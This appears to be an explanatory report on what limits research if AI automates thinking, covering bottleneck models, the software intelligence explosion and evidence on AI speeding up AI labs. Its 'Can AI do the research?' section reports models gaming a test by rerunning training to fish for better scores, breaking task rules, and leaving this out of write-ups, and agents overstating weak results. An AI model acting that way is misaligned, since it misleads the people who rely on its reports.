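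Human reviewers are a weak standard for judging AI reviewers. In 2021 NeurIPS sent 882 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on whether to accept 23 per cent of them. One committee rejected about half the papers that the other accepted. An AI reviewer could therefore be far from perfect and still improve peer review, especially if its mistakes differ from people's. We still lack a long-term comparison in which researchers repeat the studies that AI and human reviewers approved, and see whose approved studies replicate more often.

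The two views partly concern different errors. AI can probably relieve much of the shortage of reviewers for errors visible in the manuscript, such as a wrong equation or a missing control group. But no reader can tell an invented blood-pressure reading from a real one. To detect it, someone has to check the original records or repeat the measurement, which takes as long as it does in drug research.

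## Where would the limit on research move if human cognition were automated?

Suppose that from tomorrow AI does every thinking task in research at least as well as the best specialists, in whatever quantity anyone wants. It reads the literature, chooses the questions, designs the experiments, analyses the results, and writes and reviews the papers. Nothing else changes. Laboratories have the same instruments and materials, hospitals can recruit the same volunteers, cells divide at the same speed, and the same laws apply. People or existing robots still have to handle the samples. What would researchers run short of first?

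### When being smarter stops helping

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei (2024) suggests asking about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra progress a little more intelligence would bring. This is the shadow price of thinking, in the terms used for the bicycle workshop. For example, a laboratory that is short of data may gain nothing from more ideas.

Amodei, who runs Anthropic, imagines something close to the thought experiment. Millions of copies of an AI, each smarter than a Nobel prize winner in most fields, work at 10 to 100 times human speed. They have no bodies, but they can operate laboratory equipment and tell people what to do. According to Walker, in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, he said in February 2026 that he was 90 per cent confident of having such AI within ten years. He lists five things that would limit it:

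| Limiting factor | Example | What intelligence might do about it later |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Cells and animals grow at their own pace | Learn from cells what now takes live animals |
| Need for data | Physicists have more theories than accelerator data can tell apart | Help build a bigger accelerator sooner |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies pulling on one another in space | Very little |
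| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Improve the trial system, or make trials less necessary |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Complexity is the least obvious of these limits. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about a thousand.

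Amodei expects these factors to limit intelligence severely at first, then less as it finds ways around them. The thought experiment keeps instruments and laws fixed, so it describes only the early period.

### Putting numbers on it

Benjamin Jones models a laboratory that spends a fixed budget on many research tasks. People do some of the tasks, and machines, including microscopes and particle accelerators as well as computers, do the rest. The laboratory moves money towards the tasks that limit its progress. The gain from AI depends on how many tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how easily more of one task can make up for less of another (σ).

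Pay accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in the United States and other rich countries, so Jones sets the machines' share at one third. He mostly uses a σ of one half, which makes the gain with reallocation equal to 1 divided by the square of the original budget share of the tasks that are still limited.

| What becomes unlimited | Old budget share of the tasks still limited | Speed of progress |
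|---|---|---|
| Half of what machines do today | 5/6 | 1.44 times |
| Everything machines do today | 2/3 | 2.25 times |
| Everything machines do today and 25 per cent of human tasks | 1/2 | 4 times |
| Everything machines do today and 90 per cent of human tasks | 1/15 | 225 times |

The 2.25 figure is calculated as if even telescopes and laboratory buildings became unlimited while people kept doing all their present work. The 1.44 figure accounts for equipment that AI cannot replace, such as a centrifuge. The 4 and the 225 are upper limits, also calculated as if every machine were infinitely productive. All four figures compare progress per dollar immediately before and after the change. If discoveries get harder as a field advances, the gain later shrinks.

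The same formula can be applied to the thought experiment, which differs from all of these cases because accelerators and mice stay as they are. If AI did all the human work and no machine improved, only the old machine share of one third would still be limited, and progress would be 9 times as fast. If a quarter of the human tasks needed hands, it would be 4 times as fast. Both figures assume that laboratories can spend the money they save on salaries on more instruments. If nobody could supply more instruments, the fixed-inputs formula would give 3 times and 2 times.

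The answer depends even more on σ. If AI does all the human work, a σ of one quarter gives between 1.4 and 4.3 times, and a σ of three quarters gives between 27 and 81 times. Jones's best evidence for a σ of one half is a 2019 study he published with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated how the output of teams depended on their members in hundreds of scientific and technical fields. The estimate for the median field was near one half. But the study compared people, not machines, and a weak colleague may not hold a project back in the same way as a missing instrument.

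Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) use a more optimistic formula in *AI in Science*. They divide research into choosing a question, finding an idea, designing a candidate and testing it, and multiply the productivity of the four stages together. They warn that any stage can become a bottleneck. But because the stages multiply, a tenfold improvement in finding ideas brings ten times the progress however slow testing is, so their formula has no ceiling like the one Jones finds.

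In Jones's model, the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. At a σ of one half, AI has to take over about half of the human tasks before a tenfold speedup is possible. If it takes over 60 per cent, machines have to become roughly 100 times as productive for a tenfold speedup, and if it takes over 80 per cent, roughly 10 times as productive.

### Five fields

**Pure mathematics** would be held up least by work other than thinking. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) guesses that insight and routine mathematical work account for 90 per cent of what slows it down, which would allow a tenfold speedup by Amdahl's law. For commercial aviation he guesses 30 per cent, which allows only a 1.4-fold speedup, because companies also have to build prototypes, test them, satisfy regulators and replace fleets. In the thought experiment, mathematics would speed up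 more than tenfold, since checking a proof and its definitions is also thinking. The thought experiment assumes there is enough computing power, but a real laboratory has to pay for it, so it would probably be the next limit. Mathematicians who want to understand the results would also be limited by how fast they can read.

**Software** looks similar, and Jones groups it with mathematics as a field where thinking is nearly all of the work. Testing and code review, which absorbed much of the gain from AI-written code, would no longer need people. But developers would still have to find out what users want, which sometimes takes time. A company testing whether a new feature persuades customers to renew a yearly subscription may have to wait a year. The next limit is therefore likely to be information about users and the attention they can give to new programs.

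In **drug development**, the next limit would be trials in people, though better thinking would make them more productive. Phase II trials succeed 30 to 40 per cent of the time, so choosing candidates perfectly would produce roughly 2.5 to 3.5 times as many successes from the same number of trials. Better drugs also need smaller trials, which supports Amodei's argument that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. By a common rule of thumb, a trial needs about 16/d² patients in each group, where d is the drug's effect divided by the standard deviation of the outcome among patients. A weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, and a strong one with a d of 0.8 needs 25.

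Researchers would still have to follow those 25 patients for a year to learn a drug's one-year effects, and a side effect that harms one person in a thousand will probably not appear among them. Amodei thinks regulators should arguably have approved the COVID-19 vaccines in about two months instead of nine. Even with more intelligence, approval that fast would have meant accepting less than the two months of safety data that the FDA wanted after the second dose.

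**Particle physics** would run short of data. Agrawal and colleagues describe physics as short of anomalies, observations that existing theories cannot explain, and adding theorists does not produce more of them. Random error shrinks with the square root of the number of collisions, so a measurement ten times as precise takes a hundred times as many. AI could get more out of the collisions already on record and could design a better accelerator, but people would still have to build it. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's observation that computers transformed important tasks in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the work, perhaps because new tools create new human tasks. In the thought experiment, AI would take over any new cognitive tasks too.

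**Social science** has already had some of its cognitive work automated. In the talk *AI in Research & Development*, Jones (2026) pointed out that statistical software does in seconds a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, but that economists' understanding of the economy does not seem to have sped up tenfold. "Bottlenecks kill infinities," he said. This is consistent with a low σ, but also with a higher one, because economists spent little of their time on huge calculations before computers could do them, and automating a small share of the work yields a small gain.

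If all the thinking were automated, social scientists would still lack evidence about causes. Each country has only one history, and anyone who wants to know how a new kind of nursery school affects earnings at 30 has to wait about 25 years. Useful records often exist already, but access is slow, and for some projects the next limit would be permission to use them. To use US administrative data, economists may need approval from the Census Bureau, a place at a secure data centre and a review of what they want to publish.

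### Can thinking replace experiments?

These answers are based on the experiments researchers run today. Amodei is more optimistic because he thinks smarter researchers would need different ones. He argues that more than half of the progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things. The same few scientists often make several of these discoveries, many of them on small budgets, which suggests that talent is scarcer than money or equipment. Most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so AI could pursue many at once. He concludes that AI could make them at least ten times as often and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He is very sceptical that it could fit 100 years of progress into one, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others.

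His main example is CRISPR, a gene-editing tool adapted from the immune system of bacteria. Biologists had known of the bacterial system since the 1980s, he writes, but took another 25 years to realize it could be used to edit genes. Part of that delay came from a lack of data. At first biologists saw only unexplained repeats in bacterial DNA. In 2005, when databases held enough virus genomes to compare, several groups noticed that the stretches between the repeats matched viruses, and an experiment in 2007 confirmed that they were part of an immune system. But that experiment needed only bacteria and viruses that laboratories could have used much earlier, so a good enough guess would have saved years.

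Better experimental design can save a lot of time. Suppose one of 1,000 samples contains a rare microbe and the test for it takes a week. Testing one sample after another could take 19 years. Instead, a researcher could number the samples in binary, which takes ten digits, and mix ten pools. The first pool gets a little of every sample whose number has a 1 in the first position, the second pool does the same for the second position, and so on. If the test works on mixtures, the pattern of positive and negative pools gives the number of the contaminated sample. The researcher can run all ten tests at once and have the answer in a week, and getting it sooner would require a faster test.

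The opposing view is that thinking alone cannot establish many facts, however much of it is done. Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, distinguishes computational limits on human ability, as in chess, from limits of knowledge, as in medical research. A chess player could in principle work out the best move from the rules, but nobody knows enough of the rules of biology to work out whether a new drug slows Alzheimer's disease. Narayanan thinks most tasks are unlike chess. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, which sets out the view he shares with Sayash Kapoor, adds that many limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design.

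A commenter on LessWrong's page for *Machines of Loving Grace* makes the opposite complaint, that even Amodei is too cautious. The commenter asks how anyone could be confident, for most of his bottlenecks, that there is no way to speed them up or get around them. The question is fair for any one bottleneck, but being unable to rule out a workaround is not evidence that one exists or that AI would find it quickly.

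The two sides disagree most directly about simulation. It works well when scientists know the rules, as in a car crash, or have many past measurements. Agrawal and colleagues cite three conditions that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gives for a problem AI can solve: a vast number of possible combinations, a clear measure of success, and enough data or a simulator that can produce it. AlphaFold met all three, but Duraisamy estimates that the protein structures it learned from had taken doctoral students perhaps 100,000 years of work. AI weather forecasts likewise depend on more than 50 years of building simulators and combining them with sensor data.

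Researchers also have to check a new simulator against real-world results before they can trust it, and for a drug simulator those results must come from real patients. The trials used for that check could then serve thousands of later candidates. Thinking is therefore a good substitute for an experiment only when researchers have already run many like it. Amodei's forecast depends on how many biology experiments are of this familiar kind, which nobody has counted.

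### What if AI can do the physical work too?

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, drops the assumption that instruments and physical labor stay unchanged. He defines **bottleneck work** as work without which output cannot keep growing. Either people or machines do more and more of it, or its value rises without limit. His examples include producing energy and advancing science. He calls all other work supplementary, and suggests that this may include hospitality and crafts.

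The term might suggest that Restrepo expects physical work to hold research back, but he argues the opposite. He assumes that, with enough computing power and energy, AI can eventually do all work, including physical work. It then takes over every bottleneck in science, and in the long run

growth rate of knowledge = growth rate of computing power / β

where β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. If computing power grows by 30 per cent a year and β is 3, knowledge grows by 10 per cent a year. Progress is fast but does not explode, because computing power has become the limit.

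Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, replies that moving and handling things takes far more computation than reasoning does, and that machines may never manage some physical tasks. In his illustration, computing power grows by about 22 per cent a year, and AI can take over the thinking after about 12 years and the physical work after 92. The gap depends heavily on the growth rate. If computing power doubled every year, AI could take over the physical work after 27 years.

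Both models leave out waiting time because they assume that more computers or workers can always finish a task sooner. More robots would not shorten a trial that has to follow patients for 52 weeks. Robots could help run many trials at once, but the number of suitable patients would then become the limit.

### Computation, data, validation, institutions

The fields above suggest that limits might move in a fixed order, from computation to data, then to validation and finally to institutions. There is good reason to expect something like this, because the inputs that people can expand quickly should stop limiting research first. A company can buy more computing power within months. Data take longer because somebody has to make the measurements. Validation can take years when it depends on what happens to patients, and laws and professional habits can take decades to change.

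Genomics roughly followed this order, with the limit moving from sequencing to interpretation and then to counsellors and insurers. But an input that is slow to change limits only the work that needs it. Mathematicians hardly use measured data, so their limit moved directly from finding proofs to checking them. In drug research, validation was already a limit before computing and sequencing became cheap. AI developers worried about running out of text and then ran short of memory chips, so computation was a limit again.

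Institutional limits can also come first. Blekhman lists ethics approval for research on people and animals, biosafety approval for dangerous microbes, and legal agreements between universities about data and materials. These take many months, and researchers need them before they can collect anything. With the COVID-19 vaccines, public money removed the financial limit early, and testing in people then determined how quickly development could proceed. The categories also overlap, since a regulator's demand for evidence is both an institutional limit and a validation limit. The order is therefore a poor guide to any particular field, even though it is common.

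Faster thinking could make institutions a tighter limit on research. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *Could AI slow science?* that the number of scientific papers is already growing without a matching rise in progress, and that AI may widen the gap unless institutions change. A commenter on *How AI could slow scientific progress*, a forum page about the essay, objects that this doesn't answer people such as Amodei, who are talking about AI that does all of the research. The objection is right if human cognition is fully automated, because AI would then review papers as well as write them. The essay is more relevant to the years before that, when AI writes papers much faster than institutions can absorb the results.

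The limit on economic growth may lie outside research. The share of inventors in the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, but productivity growth was weak. A well-known explanation is that ideas are getting harder to find, since keeping up Moore's law takes 18 times as much research as in 1971. But EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study by Teresa Fort and colleagues that used more than four decades of data on American firms. They found that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as before, and that those ideas still help the firms grow. The study does not identify what else was slowing all firms down, but EIG suggests the slow spread of ideas between firms, slower workforce growth, and regulation that protects established companies. If that is right, automating research would produce many more inventions, but most firms might still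 be slow to use them.

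## What would limit AI research if AI did the research?

A new AI model can help its inventors develop the next one, unlike a new vaccine or catalyst. If AI did the research on AI, each improvement would also increase the amount of research a laboratory could do.

Suppose a laboratory's AI researchers make models twice as efficient, so the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes more work because they have already used the easiest ideas. If each doubling takes 1.8 times as much work as the last, twice as many researchers finish it in nine-tenths of the time. If it takes 2.2 times as much work, each doubling takes a tenth longer than the last. When the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings take about six and a half years in the first case and about 16 years in the second.

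An acceleration of the first kind that needs no extra chips is called a **software intelligence explosion**. The example assumes that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done. They would get less than twice as much done if they had to share a fixed amount of computing power for experiments, if each step had to wait for the one before, or if they were bad at deciding what to try.

### Experiments need chips too

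**Experiment compute** is the computing power that a laboratory uses for trial training runs and tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development compute for this purpose in 2024, and the rest for final training runs.

Some argue that compute would prevent an explosion, because researchers have to try a training method to find out whether it works. A million AI researchers could plan the trials better, but once they had cut out the waste, the available compute would limit how fast they made progress. Since ideas get harder to find, each new one would also take more trials, and progress would slow down.

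How tight this limit is depends on σ, which here measures how easily thinking can replace compute. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, uses the constant-elasticity function with equal weights on the two inputs. If compute stays fixed and thinking becomes unlimited, progress can reach at most 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times its present speed, as the fixed-inputs formula gives for a share of one half. The table also applies the function to smaller increases in thinking.

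| Amount of thinking multiplied by | Speed if σ = 0.71 | Speed if σ = 0.83 | Speed if σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 4.9 | 10 | 32 |
| 100,000 | 5.5 | 20 | 316 |
| No limit | 5.7 | 32 | No ceiling |

Epoch AI had based its argument on a σ of about 0.7, an estimate for labour and capital in American manufacturing. Davidson thinks a value between 0.83 and 1 is most likely for AI research.

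Some of Davidson's reasons concern the estimates themselves, which often come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while an explosion would multiply it by thousands. The estimates also count workers without allowing for smarter ones. In a survey he cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a laboratory were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one, and their median answer was six times. σ also rises when people have time to adapt, and Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could adapt in days or weeks.

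Davidson also argues that the scarce input is experiments, not compute. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest models count, and these grow with the models. Davidson replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer such experiments over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence against a σ of zero but weaker evidence against 0.7, because the leading laboratories were also hiring quickly, and the extra staff may have made up for some of the missing experiments.

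The reasons Davidson ranks highest are harder to test. One is that there are many routes to better AI, and only one of them has to avoid the compute limit. Another is that the ceilings in the table look too low. He finds it implausible that unlimited superhuman researchers could not speed up progress at least tenfold, given the many ways they could save compute. This judgement is based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could simply believe the ceiling is that low.

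He puts the chance of an explosion at 10 to 40 per cent, despite compute bottlenecks. By an explosion he means that software improves enough in under a year to match at least a 100,000-fold increase in training compute. He says that any σ between 0.83 and 1 gives similar results in the early stages. In the table, however, the results for those two values already differ by a factor of three at a thousandfold increase in thinking. Even the lowest ceiling would allow progress at 5.7 times the present speed. While that lasted, ten years of progress would take 21 months.

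### Two answers from the same four laboratories

The laboratories' own purchases should contain information about σ. If chips get cheaper relative to staff and the two are good substitutes, a laboratory will buy much more computing power per researcher. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for this in data on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. They had 27 yearly observations between 2014 and 2024, and fitted

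ln(research compute / staff) = constant + σ · ln(pay / price of compute)

This gave a σ of 2.58, which would make thinking and compute strong substitutes. They then replaced compute with the number of experiments a laboratory could run near the size of its largest models, measured as research compute divided by training compute. This change gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make researchers and large experiments perfect complements.

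The same purchases can fit both answers. Suppose a laboratory keeps the same staff while compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to pay. With a σ of 2.58, it buys about 380 times as much compute, which suggests that it readily substitutes compute for researchers. But if its largest model now also takes 380 times as much compute to train, the laboratory can run only as many full-size experiments as before, and each costs 38 times as much relative to pay. If it still runs that many with the same staff despite the higher price, σ between full-size experiments and researchers is zero.

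The disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments can replace large ones. Sometimes they can't, as with the transformer, whose advantage grew with scale. Learning reliably from tests at, say, a thousandth of full size would let researchers run a thousand times as many experiments, but that is a one-time gain. To escape the limit, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small ones.

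The data are too limited to settle this. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was one third of training compute at every laboratory in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. They acknowledge that, in the version with large experiments, this assumption fixes the number of experiments. The estimate that OpenAI spent 90 per cent on experiments implies that the ratio of research to training compute was nine to one, not one to three. Using the wrong ratio doesn't affect the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both values of σ could be wrong. The higher value also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute. With a different method it drops to 0.89, and a value below 1 means that compute does set a ceiling.

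### Steps that have to wait

Some delays would remain even with more chips. If a project needs 12 month-long experiments, and researchers need each result to design the next, the project takes a year no matter how many other experiments the laboratory runs at the same time.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, builds this into a model of growth. Most earlier models allow for some duplicated effort, but they still assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell objects that no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. In his model,

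useful research effort = the smaller of (research inputs, inputs that can usefully work at once)

He calls whatever raises the second quantity **parallelization technology**. Examples include Anthropic's software for coordinating teams of AI agents, the pooled test for a rare microbe, and a good simulator, which lets engineers test many changes to a production line at once.

If a laboratory has a million AI researchers but can keep only 10,000 usefully busy, a second million adds nothing. What happens after automation then depends on how fast that 10,000 grows:

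| Growth of parallelization technology | Result in the model |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as research inputs | The explosion goes ahead as in earlier models |
| Slower than research inputs, but faster than technology in general | An explosion still happens, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may become faster, but it does not keep accelerating |

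AI systems doing research can share code and experiment logs without years of training, so Trammell expects a large one-time jump in how many can work together. But copies of one model share its blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

Nobody knows which of the three cases applies. Trammell thinks that in the past a shortage of researchers usually held technology back more than any difficulty in dividing up the work. If so, past growth rates contain little information about that difficulty. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem and deadline, to see when extra agents start repeating one another's work.

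### How strong is the feedback?

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the whole loop at once. They define efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. Better efficiency makes models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and research effort improves efficiency. For each link they use an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. A change passes through every link in turn, so the elasticities multiply, and progress sustains its own acceleration if

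return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of efficiency on capability > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which doubling a model's training compute adds about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling efficiency adds the same. To keep the loop going, those 4.5 points would then have to double research effort, or raise it by roughly 15 per cent per point. Two successive Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, are one point apart.

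Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual effect starting from February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. By the time of Opus 4.8, models had gained 16 points, and Anthropic's engineers had reported a fourfold gain in productivity. That is about 9 per cent a point, compounded, which makes the product about 0.6. On these figures, AI speeds up its own development, but not enough to sustain the acceleration by itself.

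The fourfold gain is the engineers' own estimate and probably too high, so the true figure may be further below the threshold. But the threshold is also uncertain, since another estimate in the paper puts efficiency growth at tenfold a year when every part of the process is included. If research inputs still only tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues also think each extra point of capability has recently become more useful for research, so an average over 2025 and early 2026 may already be out of date.

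An acceleration could also start and then stop. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. By Amdahl's law, even cutting that process's compute to zero would only double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a **growth spurt**. It ends when the part that AI does not improve uses nearly all the compute. A spurt can also end because a process has little room to improve. If a program already uses half of a chip's full capacity, it can run at most twice as fast on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect the largest gains where results are easy to check, such as in making a trained model run faster, and smaller gains in designing new kinds of network.

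*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) distinguishes AI's capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, from its efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of inference compute. An intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. If only capability improves, the laboratory spreads the same number of AI workers over more tasks while ideas keep getting harder to find.

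Tadepalli calculates a return for each, which has to be above 1:

| | Best estimate | 95 per cent range | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56 per cent |
| Capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85 per cent |
| Both | | | 49 per cent |

The efficiency figure means that doubling the total research effort makes AI 2.1 times as efficient. Efficiency has to at least double for the loop to keep going. The capability figure comes from METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50 per cent success rate. Time horizons have doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the research work that still needs people. Slightly less than half of the growth in time horizons counts towards the result, because the rest came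 from using more compute.

The 49 per cent depends on ranges chosen to cover the published estimates, so it is not a forecast, as Tadepalli stresses. The more robust finding is that efficiency had the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations. But the model leaves out experiment compute and training compute, so it cannot show whether efficiency matters more than either. It also measures a task's difficulty by its length, so a quick decision about what to try next counts as easy.

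### Can AI do the research?

Some researchers have tested AI's judgement directly by giving it whole projects. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method. Epoch compared their work with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method recently invented by humans in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper introducing that method and had no internet access. Each had 3,000 hours on graphics processors and a strong existing method to improve on.

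On a generous assessment, Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. Its method slowed training, and after correcting for this and excluding gains that broke the task's rules, Epoch AI credited it with 15 per cent. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated almost identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own repeats in its write-up. A laboratory using such researchers would need people to check every result.

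Two newer models probably had the paper in their training data but still did not fully match it. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the method from memory. Claude Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several bad results. These models had the idea and still failed to make it work, so a shortage of ideas cannot be the whole problem. The comparison is harsh on the models, however, because the human method is a published success, and nobody knows how many human teams would have found something as good with 3,000 hours of computing.

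In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on broader questions, the central ones from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for running the model, further credit for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as conference submissions and gave them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

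The two agents did all the engineering without help, and their first hypotheses were much like the authors' own. But they tested these on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, and presented negative results as findings although the tests were too weak to support them. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course afterwards. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats.

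Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent and hours to spare, so extra money for running the model had a shadow price of zero, in the terms used for the bicycle workshop. They were limited by research judgement, the ability to choose a good test, recognise a dead end and tell when a question has an answer. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. But Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

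More spending did not help much in a METR test either, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. Improvements made by people cost about $2,500 in labour for each 1 per cent of extra speed. The agents found their first improvements cheaply, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. This could mean they had run out of ideas they could find, though this result comes from a single run. Prime Intellect, an AI company, also ran research agents without internet access. None of its runs produced a fundamentally new method, and the models differed widely in how well they chose experiments and interpreted noisy results.

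In all these tests, AI works alone. A laboratory can have people choose the direction and let AI do the rest, so AI could speed up research well before it can run a project by itself. In June 2026, according to The Decoder, Anthropic said that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. This is compatible with Kirgis and colleagues' results if the few decisions left to people are the kind their agents got wrong.

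### What the laboratories report

The most detailed outside examination of a laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The assessment's main result, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that Anthropic's capability scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4.

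METR guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from continuing over the next year. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The scores also mainly cover well-specified tasks, the kind agents already handle best.

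In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two in a private version of the same report and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. In a year of data, a one-time doubling of speed would look much like the start of compounding acceleration, but only the latter would continue if Anthropic stopped adding chips and staff.

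On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, moved its forecasts sharply earlier. Its main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. The estimate is a reason to doubt that any limit has stopped progress so far, but it doesn't show which limit comes next.

OpenAI thinks tasks that are hard to automate could slow progress as they take up more of researchers' time, and that compute could matter more as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record in August 2026. OpenAI said the rise coincided with more use of Codex, its coding agent, and with more available compute. Because both increased together, the record does not show which of them had been limiting the number of experiments.

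Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes, which suggests that human attention was one limit. The company credited the unusually high score of one model, Gemini 4 Argon, to more compute and organisational investment, so compute probably mattered too. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu said in an interview published in late November that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. AI's contribution may have grown in the weeks between, or the company may have applied a stricter test in October by checking whether progress had risen above its earlier trend.

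## How long does a new bottleneck last, and can it be avoided?

The importance of the next bottleneck in research depends on how long it lasts. A laboratory can wait out a six-month shortage, but a 40-year limit affects how fast a whole economy grows.

A bottleneck can end in four ways. In the bicycle workshop, for example, painting limits output to 60 bicycles an hour once welding capacity has doubled. The owner can get more of the scarce input by buying another paint booth, or find a substitute, such as coloured film that sticks to the frame. The owner can also redesign the process, for instance by painting frames in batches of one colour so that the painters clean their spray guns less often. Or the workshop can drop the step and sell its bicycles in bare metal.

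Buying more of the scarce input is the easiest solution to plan, but it takes as long as building the extra capacity and fails when the supply is fixed. The other solutions can get around a fixed supply, but someone has to think of them first. Dropping a step can be the quickest solution if people accept the risk, as some software companies have done by giving up human code review.

### Nitrogen from the air

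The British chemist William Crookes (1898) warned in *Address of the President before the British Association* that the world would run short of wheat. He estimated that farmers could add about 100 million acres of wheat, enough for the growing population until 1931. After that, each acre would have to yield more, and higher yields require nitrogen. Most of the air is nitrogen gas, but wheat can use only "fixed" nitrogen, which is combined with other elements, as in ammonia or nitrate.

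At Rothamsted, an English experimental farm, a field without manure had averaged 11.9 bushels an acre over 13 years. With 560 pounds of sodium nitrate an acre each year, plus other minerals, it averaged 36.4 bushels over the next 13 years. Each extra bushel therefore took about 23 pounds of nitrate. Raising the world average from 12.7 bushels to 20 would take 12 million tons a year. Chile had the only large deposits, which Crookes thought might last 50 years at about a million tons a year, but no more than four years at the rate needed for 20 bushels.

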